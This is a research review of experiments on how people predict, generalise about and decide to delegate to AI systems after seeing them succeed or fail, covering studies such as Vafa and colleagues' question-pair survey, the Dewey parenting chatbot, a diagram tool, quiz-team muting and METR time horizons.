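To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. Fifty-seven of the tasks are the subjects covered by MMLU, which include law, literature and mathematics. The other 22 come from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks that its designers expected to be difficult for language models. Participants on Prolific estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their forecast. Each participant did this for fifteen pairs of questions.

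In a pilot with random pairs, most forecasts did not change. This is sensible, since a right answer about a television sitcom is almost no evidence of skill at arithmetic. But it meant that a survey of random pairs would record few changes. The researchers therefore ran the survey in seven stages. After each one, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and drew most of the next stage from the pairs it ranked highest. These stages produced 18,480 judgements. For a final test, at least eight people judged each of 492 further pairs. Counting the majority response for each pair as one judgement brings the total to 18,972.

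BERT predicted which of the test pairs would change the majority's forecast with an AUC of 0.81. A predictor using only whether the previous answer was right scored 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised the score to 0.69. So people generalise in a fairly regular way, and they do more than group questions by subject. The 0.81 probably overstates how well BERT would do on ordinary pairs. Two thirds of the test pairs came from the top 1% of BERT's own ranking and the other third from the bottom 1%, and such extreme cases are easier to tell apart. GPT-4 scored 0.64 on the same test, but it was given ten examples of human judgements and BERT was given all 18,480.

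The researchers also used BERT to estimate how people would react to 10,000 random pairs. On average, the estimated chance that a forecast would change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one, and the survey responses had the same pattern. This difference need not be a bias, because someone who expects an AI to be right most of the time is more surprised by a failure and learns more from it, as in the earlier example of a system that gets either 90% or 70% of tasks right.

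Some participants gave reasons other than difficulty for their predictions. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know", which is how people might think about a calculator. Another assumed that the model would do badly on questions anyone could look up online, which seems backwards for a system trained on much of the internet.

Some of the participants' inferences look reasonable but were wrong. After seeing Llama-2 70B, Meta's largest model of that generation, correctly work out what share of extra income a household would spend, participants raised their forecasts for a sum with small whole numbers, but the model got it wrong. It also correctly tracked where one footballer ended up after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical question about a teammate.

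In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues compared how participants generalise about AI and about people. Participants knew that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which were which, so they had to use the same rule for both. The more confident they were that a person would answer correctly, the more often that person was right, but this relationship was much less clear for AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* summarises the work mainly by this contrast, although the evidence is thin. It comes from 585 pairs of questions on school chemistry and simple logic puzzles, and fifteen people supplied all the human answers.

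### GPT-4 at low and high stakes

The best-known result in the paper is about which models people would read most accurately. Vafa and colleagues took 500 random pairs of questions and put them to eight language models. They then used BERT to estimate what a person would believe about each model's second answer after seeing its first. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *b* is the person's forecast, the score for a pair is

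$$yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b).$$

A forecaster scores higher by being confident when the AI is right and doubtful when it is wrong, and α sets how heavily the wrong answers count relative to the right ones. Vafa and colleagues match each α to a user who delegates when the forecast is at least α/(1+α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. They divide the total by a perfect forecaster's total, so the best possible score is 1.

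| Model | 50% bar | 90% bar | 95% bar | 99% bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the 50% bar and last at the 99% bar. Alpaca, a small model from 2023, did the opposite. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence and so lead them to overuse the models when mistakes have serious consequences.

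The scores support this less strongly than the ranks suggest. At the 99% bar, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and the researchers give no margins of error. GPT-4 was still first at the 90% bar. When they repeated the analysis with a different scoring rule, it stayed first at 95% and fell to last only at 99%.

The score also doesn't reward a model for making fewer mistakes. With α at 99, it is almost entirely the average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. Scores of 0.38 or 0.39 mean that the simulated person gave those wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them. Suppose a strong model misses 20 questions in 100 and a weak one misses 65, and that people accept 63% of the strong model's wrong answers and 61% of the weak one's. They accept about 13 wrong answers from the strong model and 40 from the weak one, yet the strong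 model can get the lower score. The formula also doesn't apply the 99% threshold to anyone's decisions. A user who needs 99% confidence but is only a little over 60% confident would not delegate to either model.

GPT-4's lead at the 50% bar may also have little to do with how well people understood it. Someone who had learned nothing and gave every answer a 62% chance of being right would score 0.57 with a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.46 with one that is right 35% of the time. The difference between those scores is about the same as the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca.

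It is still reasonable to worry about stronger models, because people see them succeed more often, and each success can raise their forecasts for questions the model will miss as well as for those it will get right. In these data the effect is only a point or two. It could be larger for real users, because the 500 pairs were random and most random pairs don't change anyone's forecast. A user who tries an AI on something similar before trusting it will generalise much more. To measure that, researchers would need people's actual decisions about related questions, and newer models than the eight compared here, which all date from 2024 or earlier.

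### How far one right answer carries in newer models

Several later studies used newer models but did not ask people what they believed about them, though they help to show when a user would be right to generalise. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines an inference that teachers often make, such as that someone who can explain what a haiku is can also recognise one. In the paper, a set of questions is a keystone if a person could answer all of them correctly only by understanding the concept. Exams work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and a good keystone rules out all of them. If an AI can misunderstand in other ways, it can pass the exam without understanding the concept.

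"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example, and equally often at editing one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They misjudged whether an example fitted a little over a quarter of the time, while guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

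A user who took a good definition as proof of competence would therefore have been wrong quite often with these models. Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone so that a person who passes it can apply the concept. But defining a concept may not be a keystone for people, since many students can recite a definition and then misapply it.

*Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) found a similar mismatch between subjects in a broader comparison. It used the results of more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks to check whether abilities that go together in people also go together in AI. Some did, particularly in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but others were uncorrelated. The comparison included too few very large models, the kind most people use, to give a reliable answer about them.

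The November 2026 test by Kelly and colleagues found more encouraging results for nearly identical questions. Each question had four versions, which differed only in details such as names, the order of clauses or parts of the picture. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. If every try were independent, with a 97% chance of success, a model would get all sixteen tries on a set of four versions right only 61% of the time. The five models averaged 85.8%, so their mistakes were concentrated in particular questions, and a right answer was good evidence, though not proof, that a model would answer the other versions correctly. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were failures of visual perception, so a user who has only seen an AI handle text has reason to be cautious about trusting it with pictures.

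### Carrying expectations between tasks

The user in the calculus example went wrong by taking success in two topics as evidence about a third. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* found that people expect an AI's abilities in different topics to be correlated, more so than a person's. In the experiment, 203 people answered sets of twelve trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated how many questions a partner had got right. The partner was either a person or an AI, and the researchers chose AI models whose accuracy in each topic was close to the human partners'.

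Two thirds of the participants saw the true scores after each set. Those with a low-scoring AI partner began by overestimating it on average, and after the first round they lowered their estimates in all four topics, including maths and video games, where they had underestimated it. Estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After sixteen sets, participants' estimates for the AI's best and worst topics were still too close together. Someone who expects an AI to perform similarly across topics has little reason to divide work by topic, which makes all-or-nothing adoption more likely.

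The grammar, travel and image tasks that Biswas and colleagues used have much less in common. Participants did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order. In each round they either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's, and gave a forecast for the next round. Instead of using a real AI, the researchers scripted its answers to be right in 30% of the grammar rounds, 60% of the travel rounds and 90% of the image rounds. Because the results describe people's behaviour and not any model's, they should go out of date slowly.

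Participants whose forecasts were ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with forecasts about three points higher, or four in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants were using what appeared to be one system, and it is reasonable to think that a system that does badly at one task may be badly made in general.

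It is also unclear how much of this was carried over, because some people are optimistic about AI and will give high forecasts in every task, whatever happened in the last one. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the effect fell to 0.4 points per ten and was not statistically different from zero. This comparison probably underestimates carry-over, because a participant who happens to start the second task with an unusually high forecast will tend to finish it high too, then start the third closer to normal, which looks like the opposite of carry-over.

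The order of the tasks gives cleaner evidence because it was random. For every ten points of AI accuracy in the previous task, the starting forecast in the next was 0.9 points higher. Starting forecasts were therefore about five points higher after the image task than after the grammar task. Some of that difference may be due to the tasks themselves, because the image task always had the accurate AI and the grammar task always had the poor one. The general trust in automation that people arrived with mattered at least as much as the accuracy they had just seen, since each extra point on a five-point trust scale went with a starting forecast about eight points higher.

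The same three researchers had studied carry-over between languages in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), in which people wrote persuasive texts with a multilingual AI. They suggest people may be more likely to generalise to an English model from a Spanish model's errors than from a Chinese model's, because Chinese is in a different language family. If so, how similar two tasks seem would affect how much people carry over, as it did with the question pairs in the survey by Vafa and colleagues.

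### Learning at half speed

Within each task, participants in the scripted experiment moved their forecasts in the right direction but not far enough. How far each person should have moved depended on how firmly they held their first forecast. To measure this, Biswas and colleagues asked participants at the start of a task what they would forecast if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong.

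Take someone who starts at 60% and says they would go to 64% after a right answer and 54% after a wrong one. These numbers fit a person who treats the first forecast as if it came from nine earlier answers. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the *t*-th answer should move the forecast by

$$\frac{f_t-m_{t-1}}{n_0+t},$$

where $f_t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $m_{t-1}$ is the forecast that Bayes' rule gives before that answer, and $n_0$ is the number of imagined earlier answers, here nine. A right answer in the first round should move this person by (1 − 0.6)/10, or four points.

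On average, participants moved 0.52 times as far as the formula requires. The shortfall adds up over a task. Someone who starts the grammar task at 70% with the same firmness and sees three right answers in ten should finish at 49%. If they move only about half as far, they finish at 59%, almost twice the AI's true accuracy of 30%.

Participants revised their forecasts about half as much as their own answers implied they would. Part of the gap could be noise, because random error in those answers makes people look slower to update than they are. People are not used to questions about hypothetical forecasts, and many of their answers were inconsistent with each other, so the strictest analysis could use only 3,430 of the updates. Looser rules for which answers to keep put the figure between 0.47 and 0.49.

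Participants also got better feedback than most users do, because they saw the correct answer after every round. A programmer whose code won't run gets similar feedback, but a traveller who follows a mediocre itinerary may never find out that there was a better one, and would presumably learn even more slowly than the participants did.

### From belief to delegation

Participants delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. From a 50% chance of delegating, a forecast of the AI's accuracy that was ten points higher raised the chance to about 55%, and self-confidence ten points higher lowered it to about 46%. Biswas and colleagues call belief about the AI the dominant driver of delegation, but the difference in size between its effect and that of self-confidence (1.92 against 1.54 in their statistical model's units) is uncertain, because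 each estimate has a standard error of about a third of a unit.

Good decisions would also produce near-equal effects. Participants could earn a bonus for performance, and when only accuracy matters, ten points more for the AI should count as much as ten points less for oneself. But someone who strictly compared the two numbers would switch completely as soon as one passed the other, while these participants' choices shifted only slightly.

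The effect of participants' forecasts on delegation also differed between tasks. It was strongest in grammar, where the AI was usually wrong, and a little over half as strong in the image task, where participants already delegated often. Overly high forecasts therefore had the most influence in the task where delegating did the most harm.

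## How people react when AI fails at something easy

In Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment, people lowered their forecasts for ChatGPT about 5 percentage points more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. That extra drop might not change what people delegate, because their forecasts may still be high enough to make delegating worthwhile. Researchers have to measure use as well as belief to find out whether easy failures drive users away.

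### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Psychologists studied reactions to machine errors years before ChatGPT. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict from application data how well business students had done. For ten paid rounds, participants had to rely either on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model. Some had first watched the model make fifteen predictions and seen the right answer after each. The model predicted better than the participants did, but those who had watched it were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat them. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion and attributed it to people losing confidence faster in a machine than in a person who makes the same mistake.

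A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts slightly. Other researchers found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer a machine's judgement to a person's. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tried to reconcile the two by combining more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants in total. According to a summary from MIT's Sloan business school, people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a person and the task didn't need a personal touch, as in forecasting a product's sales. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that it depends heavily on context and often on how researchers study it.

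These averages don't help much in predicting how someone will react to a particular mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues compared a machine's mistakes with a person's. To find out whether failures on easy tasks do more damage, researchers would need to compare different mistakes by the same machine.

### The parenting chatbot

Dewey is a chatbot on ParentData, a pregnancy and parenting website created by the economist Emily Oster. It matches each question to the most similar one on a list of questions with approved answers, then displays that answer. When it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question. One parent asked for the best car seat to buy and got advice on brands of baby food. Another, who worded the question slightly differently, got advice on where in the car to install the seat. Neither answer helps a parent choose a seat, but a person might conceivably make the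 second mistake.

Dreyfuss and Raux labelled about 2,200 real conversations and found about 40 pairs in which two people had asked the same question and Dewey had misunderstood both. One group of parents rated the usefulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Another estimated the chance that a reasonable person would misunderstand the question as Dewey had. The researchers kept five pairs in which both answers had the same median usefulness, either 1 or 2, but one misunderstanding looked more reasonable. The median estimates were between 0.5% and 12% for the less reasonable misunderstandings and between 13% and 24.5% for the more reasonable ones, so parents thought few people would make even the more reasonable errors.

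In the summer of 2024, 905 current or prospective parents each read five conversations. The first three were good and the same for everyone. The last two were failures: 451 participants read reasonable failures from the pairs, and 454 read unreasonable ones. After each conversation, participants forecast the chance that Dewey would correctly answer a random parenting question. At the end, they chose between links to Dewey and to a collection of more than 500 articles, both free.

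Forecasts fell in both groups after the failures, but they fell 80% more among participants who saw unreasonable failures. After the first failure, that group's forecasts were already about 14 percentage points lower than the other group's. Of the participants who saw unreasonable failures, 39% chose the link to Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux also used IP addresses to check who asked Dewey a question in the following three weeks. About 6 people (1.3%) did so after unreasonable errors, compared with about 15 (3.3%) after reasonable ones. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and one more user in the first group would have raised the p-value to about 0.08. The link choice is much better evidence that unreasonable errors put people off, because all 905 participants made it.

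Dreyfuss and Raux think participants read too much into the strange answers. Most of Dewey's answers are useful, and it measures similarity differently from a person, so a bizarre mismatch doesn't mean that Dewey is generally poor. After only five conversations, though, participants could reasonably take a bizarre answer as a bad sign.

The paired answers may also not have been equally useless. Their median usefulness ratings matched, but in all five pairs the more reasonable answer had the higher mean, by an average of 0.3 points on the five-point scale. None of the individual gaps was significant, but with about 26 raters per answer, only a large gap would have been. The researchers adjusted for usefulness in their analysis, which reduces this concern.

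The pair about eating chicken salad during pregnancy had the largest gap. The less reasonable answer was about chicken liver. The more reasonable one began with "Absolutely" and then praised leafy greens, which a hurried reader could take as a yes. The researchers coloured the last two questions differently to draw attention to them, but didn't tell participants that the answers were wrong. Some participants may have kept trusting Dewey because they missed the mistake, and a mistake like that is more dangerous than one about baby food.

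### Mistakes that people miss

An experiment with made-up labels gives an idea of how much it matters whether people notice errors. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues showed people 30 sentences in which shoppers described a laptop or a jacket they wanted. Each sentence had a label, "laptop" or "jacket", and participants said whether it was correct. In three groups of 45 people, 8 of the 30 labels were wrong, an accuracy of 73%. The wrong labels were on easy sentences for one group, on difficult ones for another, and on sentences that could describe either product, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one", for the third.

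Participants estimated the accuracy at 66% when the mistakes were on easy sentences, 73% when they were on difficult ones and 78% when they were on impossible ones. They seem to have given the lowest estimate for easy mistakes because they noticed more of them, not because each one they noticed counted for more. When judging individual sentences, the group with easy mistakes had accepted 64% of the labels as correct, very close to its final estimate. The group with impossible sentences had accepted 86%, because people tended to agree with the label when they were unsure.

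People can also spot a mistake more easily when they know the answer themselves. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants tried to recognise a picture they had seen before. They then received a recommendation from an automated aid and gave a final answer. A wrong recommendation reduced their trust slightly more if they had got the picture right on their own, although the difference was only marginally significant. Whether their final answer was wrong had a larger effect on trust.

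### The diagram experiment

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of the kind people use to plan projects, each with three to seven connected boxes. The researchers arranged for the tool to fail at one, three or five diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants guessed the outcome of each attempt and then saw a summary that included the error rate, so that nobody could overlook the failures. The researchers preregistered the experiment, meaning they published their hypotheses before collecting the data.

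Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what using the tool is worth to them. Someone who doesn't mind risk or effort and expects a 60% chance of success should bid 30 cents.

People valued the tool less when it failed more often, bidding an average of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether it had failed on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference of about 1 cent before rounding, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The gap was no wider among participants who had seen several errors.

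Anthis and colleagues chose a sample large enough to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 cents in bids, but even two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from bids about 1 cent higher after easy errors than after hard ones to bids about 3 cents lower. Easy failures were therefore unlikely to have been much worse than hard ones in this setting, but the experiment does not rule out that failing at simple diagrams was as damaging as making two more errors.

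The result is also consistent with the maths experiment. The 5-point difference there would be worth 2.5 cents on a 50-cent prize, which is inside the interval. The effect on bids could easily be even smaller, because bids responded weakly to everything. When the tool's success rate fell from 90% to 50%, the average bid fell by 6 cents, equivalent to only 12 percentage points. Participants had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams, and doubts about their prompting may have kept bids low regardless of what they had seen.

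One of the preregistered tests provides only weak evidence that easy errors are worse. The researchers tested whether easy errors reduced bids at least as much as hard errors that outnumbered them by two, allowing a 5-cent margin. The results passed when they compared three easy errors with five hard ones, and narrowly failed when they compared one with three. But two extra errors lowered bids by less than 5 cents, so the results could pass even if difficulty made no difference.

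Two other results do give the idea some support. Before and after the experiment, participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", and easy errors had a slightly worse effect on these ratings than hard ones (p = 0.036 one-sided, about 0.07 two-sided). Among participants who had seen five errors, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after easy errors than after hard ones.

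This second result came from an exploratory search through dozens of comparisons, though the researchers corrected for making so many. But its standard errors are about as small as those for the whole sample, which suggests that the analysis treated several bids from the same person as independent. If so, the result is less certain than it looks.

### Why unreasonable errors mattered for Dewey

| | Parenting chatbot | Diagram tool |
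|---|---|---|
| Difference between the failures | How reasonable the misunderstanding looked | How complex the failed diagram was |
| Failures each person saw | 2 in 5 | 1, 3 or 5 in 10 |
| Told how often it failed | No | Yes |
| Alternative to using the AI | Free articles | No chance of the prize |
| Effect on use | 39% chose it instead of 49% | Bids about 1 cent lower, not significant |

The most important difference between the experiments is probably the kind of mistake the AI made. Both versions of the car seat question were equally easy, but the answers differed in how strange they looked. In the diagram experiment, the failures were similar, and a diagram with three boxes is only somewhat easier to draw than one with seven. People may be put off by absurd answers but care little whether an ordinary failure was on an easy task or a hard one.

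Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind an odd pattern of failures if they can recognize it. People don't fault a calculator for being unable to write a letter, for example. In their experiment, the diagrams ran from simple to complex or from complex to simple, so the pattern was easy to spot. They expect people would bid less if the failures were random or depended on something obscure, such as unusual characters in the labels, but they haven't tested this.

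Averaging the bids could also have hidden an effect. Participants bid on two fairly simple diagrams, four of medium difficulty and two complex ones. Someone who had learned that the tool fails at simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for the complex ones. Someone who had learned that it fails at complex diagrams should have done the reverse. The two groups' average bids could then be nearly equal even if everyone paid close attention to difficulty. Separate averages for simple and complex diagrams would show whether this happened. If people followed the ability model instead, failures on simple diagrams should have lowered their bids for every kind of diagram.

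The alternatives to the AI also differed. Parents who doubted Dewey could take the articles instead and lose nothing, so a small drop in confidence was enough to change their choice. Participants who didn't get to use the diagram tool had no other way to win the 50 cents.

### An AI that fails at one of two jobs

In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) studied whether an AI's failures at one job affect what people delegate to it in another. Their 611 participants played farmers who had to predict how much water two invented crops would need, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. Participants received a rule of thumb for the easy crop (look mainly at the wind and ignore the temperature) but had to find their own rule for the hard one. They saw the AI's predictions for both crops in 20 simulated rounds and 10 practice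 rounds. Then, in each of 10 paid rounds, they made their own predictions and decided separately for each crop whether to use the AI's instead.

If the AI predicts the hard crop equally well in two versions of the experiment, people should delegate that crop equally often in both, even if the AI's accuracy on the easy crop differs. Economists call this choice independence. Erlei and colleagues tested it by giving some participants an AI that made the best possible predictions for both crops, and others an AI that did so for only one. They ran the experiment with two kinds of random variation in the crops' needs, one that was small but always present and one that was usually zero but occasionally large.

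| Crop that people could delegate | Random variation | AI good at both crops | AI poor at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, occasional | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, constant | 78% | 73% (not significant) |
| Hard | Large, occasional | 71% | 82% |

Participants violated choice independence, but not in the way the ability model predicts. When the AI failed at the easy crop, delegation of the hard crop didn't change significantly in one case and rose by 11 percentage points in the other, although under the model this failure should cast serious doubt on the AI's work on the hard crop. Failing at the hard crop should do less damage to trust, according to the model, but it reduced delegation of the easy crop by 11 points in both cases.

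Erlei and colleagues did not expect the rise. Participants in that condition trusted the AI less overall but had more confidence in its predictions for the hard crop, perhaps because those looked good next to its poor ones. How much people needed the AI probably mattered too. Their own predictions were off by an average of 12 to 14 units for the hard crop and 8 or 9 for the easy one, while the AI at its best was off by about 2.5 to 3. They had a useful rule for the easy crop, so they lost less by turning the AI down there. They also had 30 rounds of evidence about the AI's predictions for each crop, so they had little reason to judge it on one crop by its performance on the other.

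The experiment also tested whether large, occasional errors put people off more than small, constant ones. When the AI's only errors came from random variation, the kind of variation made no significant difference to delegation in the main analysis. When the AI also had a flaw, participants were harsher on one that was 10 to 14 units out every time than on one that was 24 units out half the time, at least for the easy crop, though the evidence for this was only moderate. The random variation also differed between these two groups, so the type of flaw may not explain all of the difference. Even the larger errors were ordinary mistakes in a water forecast, and none was as strange as answering a question about car seats with advice on baby food.

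## How accurate people's forecasts of AI are

In Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment, people saw only the questions. They predicted ChatGPT's average accuracy almost exactly but could hardly tell which questions it would miss. Two other experiments measured how well people predict success when they can watch an AI at work.

### Watching an AI land a spaceship

Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, had 119 university students play lunar lander, a video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags. Each student practised for 30 rounds, and on average 10.5% of their landings succeeded.

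The students then watched recordings of 20 landings by a neural network and 20 by a human operator. Each recording stopped between half and three quarters of the way through the landing, and the students guessed whether it would succeed. The network and the human each succeeded in 60% of their landings. The researchers drew one landing at random from each set and paid 8 Swiss francs for a correct guess.

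Some of the students knew who was flying. Their guesses were right this often (the last row weights the first two by the 60% success rate):

| | Neural network | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings | 62% | 70% |
| Failed landings | 54% | 66% |
| All landings | 59% | 68% |

Watching recordings of the network's flights made the students no more accurate than always guessing "success," which would have been right 60% of the time. They could still tell its successes from its failures a little, predicting success for 62% of its successful landings and 46% of its failed ones, a gap of 16 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for the human operator.

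Attitudes to AI don't explain the difference, because the students who didn't know who was flying had almost the same results. Kandul and colleagues attribute it to flying style. People usually steady the ship above the landing pad and then bring it down. The network tended to fly outside the flags, touch down there and slide along the ground to the middle. A student who had just spent 30 rounds trying to land the human way could easily have thought the network was failing. If so, the students assumed the AI would land the way people do, whereas the participants in the maths experiment assumed it would struggle with the problems people find hard.

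The students didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the network. Before learning their scores, they estimated how many of their 20 guesses about each pilot were right. On average they gave the same figure for both, which was about right for the network and slightly too low for the human operator. Kandul and colleagues worry that people who supervise AI will see no reason to close this gap if they don't know about it.

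Students whose own success rate at the game was 10 percentage points higher thought that about 2 percentage points more of their predictions were right, but their predictions were no more accurate. However, the students made so few successful landings that this is a weak test of whether real expertise helps.

The experiment used only one network, and the students got no feedback on their guesses. Someone who saw how each landing ended would probably soon learn that the sideways slide usually works.

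### Muting a quiz partner

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who got feedback and who lost points when their AI was wrong. They ran two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team had two AI partners, built on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In one part of the game, a moderator read questions whose clues started hard and got easier. Any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong one before the end of the question lost the team 5 and barred the whole team from answering that question again. Between questions, teams could mute an AI partner, which kept it out of this part for the rest of the 20-question game. Teams that left the AI on were delegating to it, since it answered for them without anyone checking.

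One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute the AI.

The delegation rule from the start of this report shows roughly when a team should mute its AI. A right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 5, and nobody checks the answers, so the rule needs no term for checking. If a team would expect 4 points from a question without its AI, the AI should answer only if its chance of being right is above (4 + 5)/(10 + 5), or 60%. This leaves out the other team's benefit from a wrong answer. The AI systems were right on between 30% and 80% of the tournament's questions, so a team could make a mistake by muting an accurate AI or by keeping an inaccurate one.

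Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points per game by choosing when to mute their AI partners than they would have by leaving them on throughout. The exception was a strong team that muted too readily. Overall, the teams gained 79% of what was possible with advance knowledge of every question and every AI answer. An AI's recent accuracy best predicted whether a team would mute it. Teams also muted up to 30% more on topics the AI systems found harder, such as music and spatial reasoning.

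Their timing was much worse. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early decisions came almost ten questions too soon on average, or about half a game. The late ones missed the best moment by less, which helps explain how teams still got most of the available points.

"Too late" is also harsh, because the oracle can mute a bad partner before its first mistake, while a team has to see some of the AI's answers to find out how good it is. It would be fairer to compare teams with the best rule that uses only the answers they have already seen.

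The estimated gains have two weaknesses. When an AI interrupted with a wrong answer, nobody can know whether a human teammate would have got the question right. The estimates also compare muting only with leaving the AI on, so they don't show how much of the gain came from muting the right partner at the right time. A team that muted both partners before the first question might have gained something too.

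Separate evidence suggests that the players could tell good AI systems from bad ones. Teams took turns choosing their AI partners, which they knew only by nickname and from earlier rounds. The order in which teams picked the systems correlated with the points those systems earned, at 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 in the online one, but each figure is based on only eight systems and the second is not statistically significant. Ordinary users will probably do worse, because these were keen quiz players who heard the right answer to every question.

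### A test where the human yardstick points the wrong way

Most users don't have a record of how often their AI is right or wrong, so they predict whether it will succeed at a task from how hard the task is for people. This misleads them only when the task's difficulty is different for AI.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues had four people try each of 315 candidate questions without calculators or other aids. They compared the results with those of 18 models on the 136 questions that reached the final test. People were right 76% of the time on maths and symbol manipulation and 84% of the time on pictures. The models were right 98% of the time on the maths questions but only 83% of the time on the pictures.

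Across 19 narrower types of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse on the types where people did better. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest types for people and the hardest for models.

A question got into the test only if it looked simple for a person and at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. That filter can produce a negative correlation by itself, so the correlation doesn't establish that human difficulty is a misleading guide to AI performance.

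Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 text questions and 100 picture questions. Ninety of the text questions are plain, and people get them right 98% of the time and models always do. The other ten are fiddly, and people get them right 76% of the time and models 95%. People get the picture questions right 90% of the time and models 85%. The filter removes the plain text questions, because no model fails them, and keeps the rest.

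| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All text questions | 96% | 99.5% |
| All picture questions | 90% | 85% |
| Text questions after the filter | 76% | 95% |
| Picture questions after the filter | 90% | 85% |

Before the questions are filtered, pictures are harder than text for both people and models. Afterwards, pictures are still harder for models, but text is harder for people. Someone who saw only the filtered questions would conclude that opposite things are difficult for people and AI.

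Kelly and colleagues warn that their human and model figures come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. The filter could also affect the order, but they collected human answers only for questions that passed it, so we can't tell from their data how much of the −0.64 correlation is due to the filter. The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only 19 types of question. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to −0.85.

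In the final test, the models were right 89% of the time on questions that all four people had solved and 93% of the time on those that only three had solved. This is a weak test of whether questions that are harder for people are also harder for the models, because the number of people who solved each question varied so little. Even if nine in ten people can solve a question, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of four will miss it.

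The results also suggest that models share weaknesses. In one set of four nearly identical spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, but models rarely failed the other three. People may therefore predict where an AI will fail better from experience with another AI than from experience with people.

### Tasks that take people longer

The best-known evidence that AI struggles more with tasks that people find harder comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

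METR's original method estimates this by assuming that a model's chance of success *p* falls with human time *t* according to

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t.$$

A more capable model has a higher α, and β controls how much the odds of success fall each time the time a person needs for the task doubles. If β is 0.6 and a model has a time horizon of one hour, the formula gives it a 77% chance of success on a task that takes a person 15 minutes, 50% on a one-hour task and 23% on a four-hour task. A user who knew these figures could forecast success from the task's length alone.

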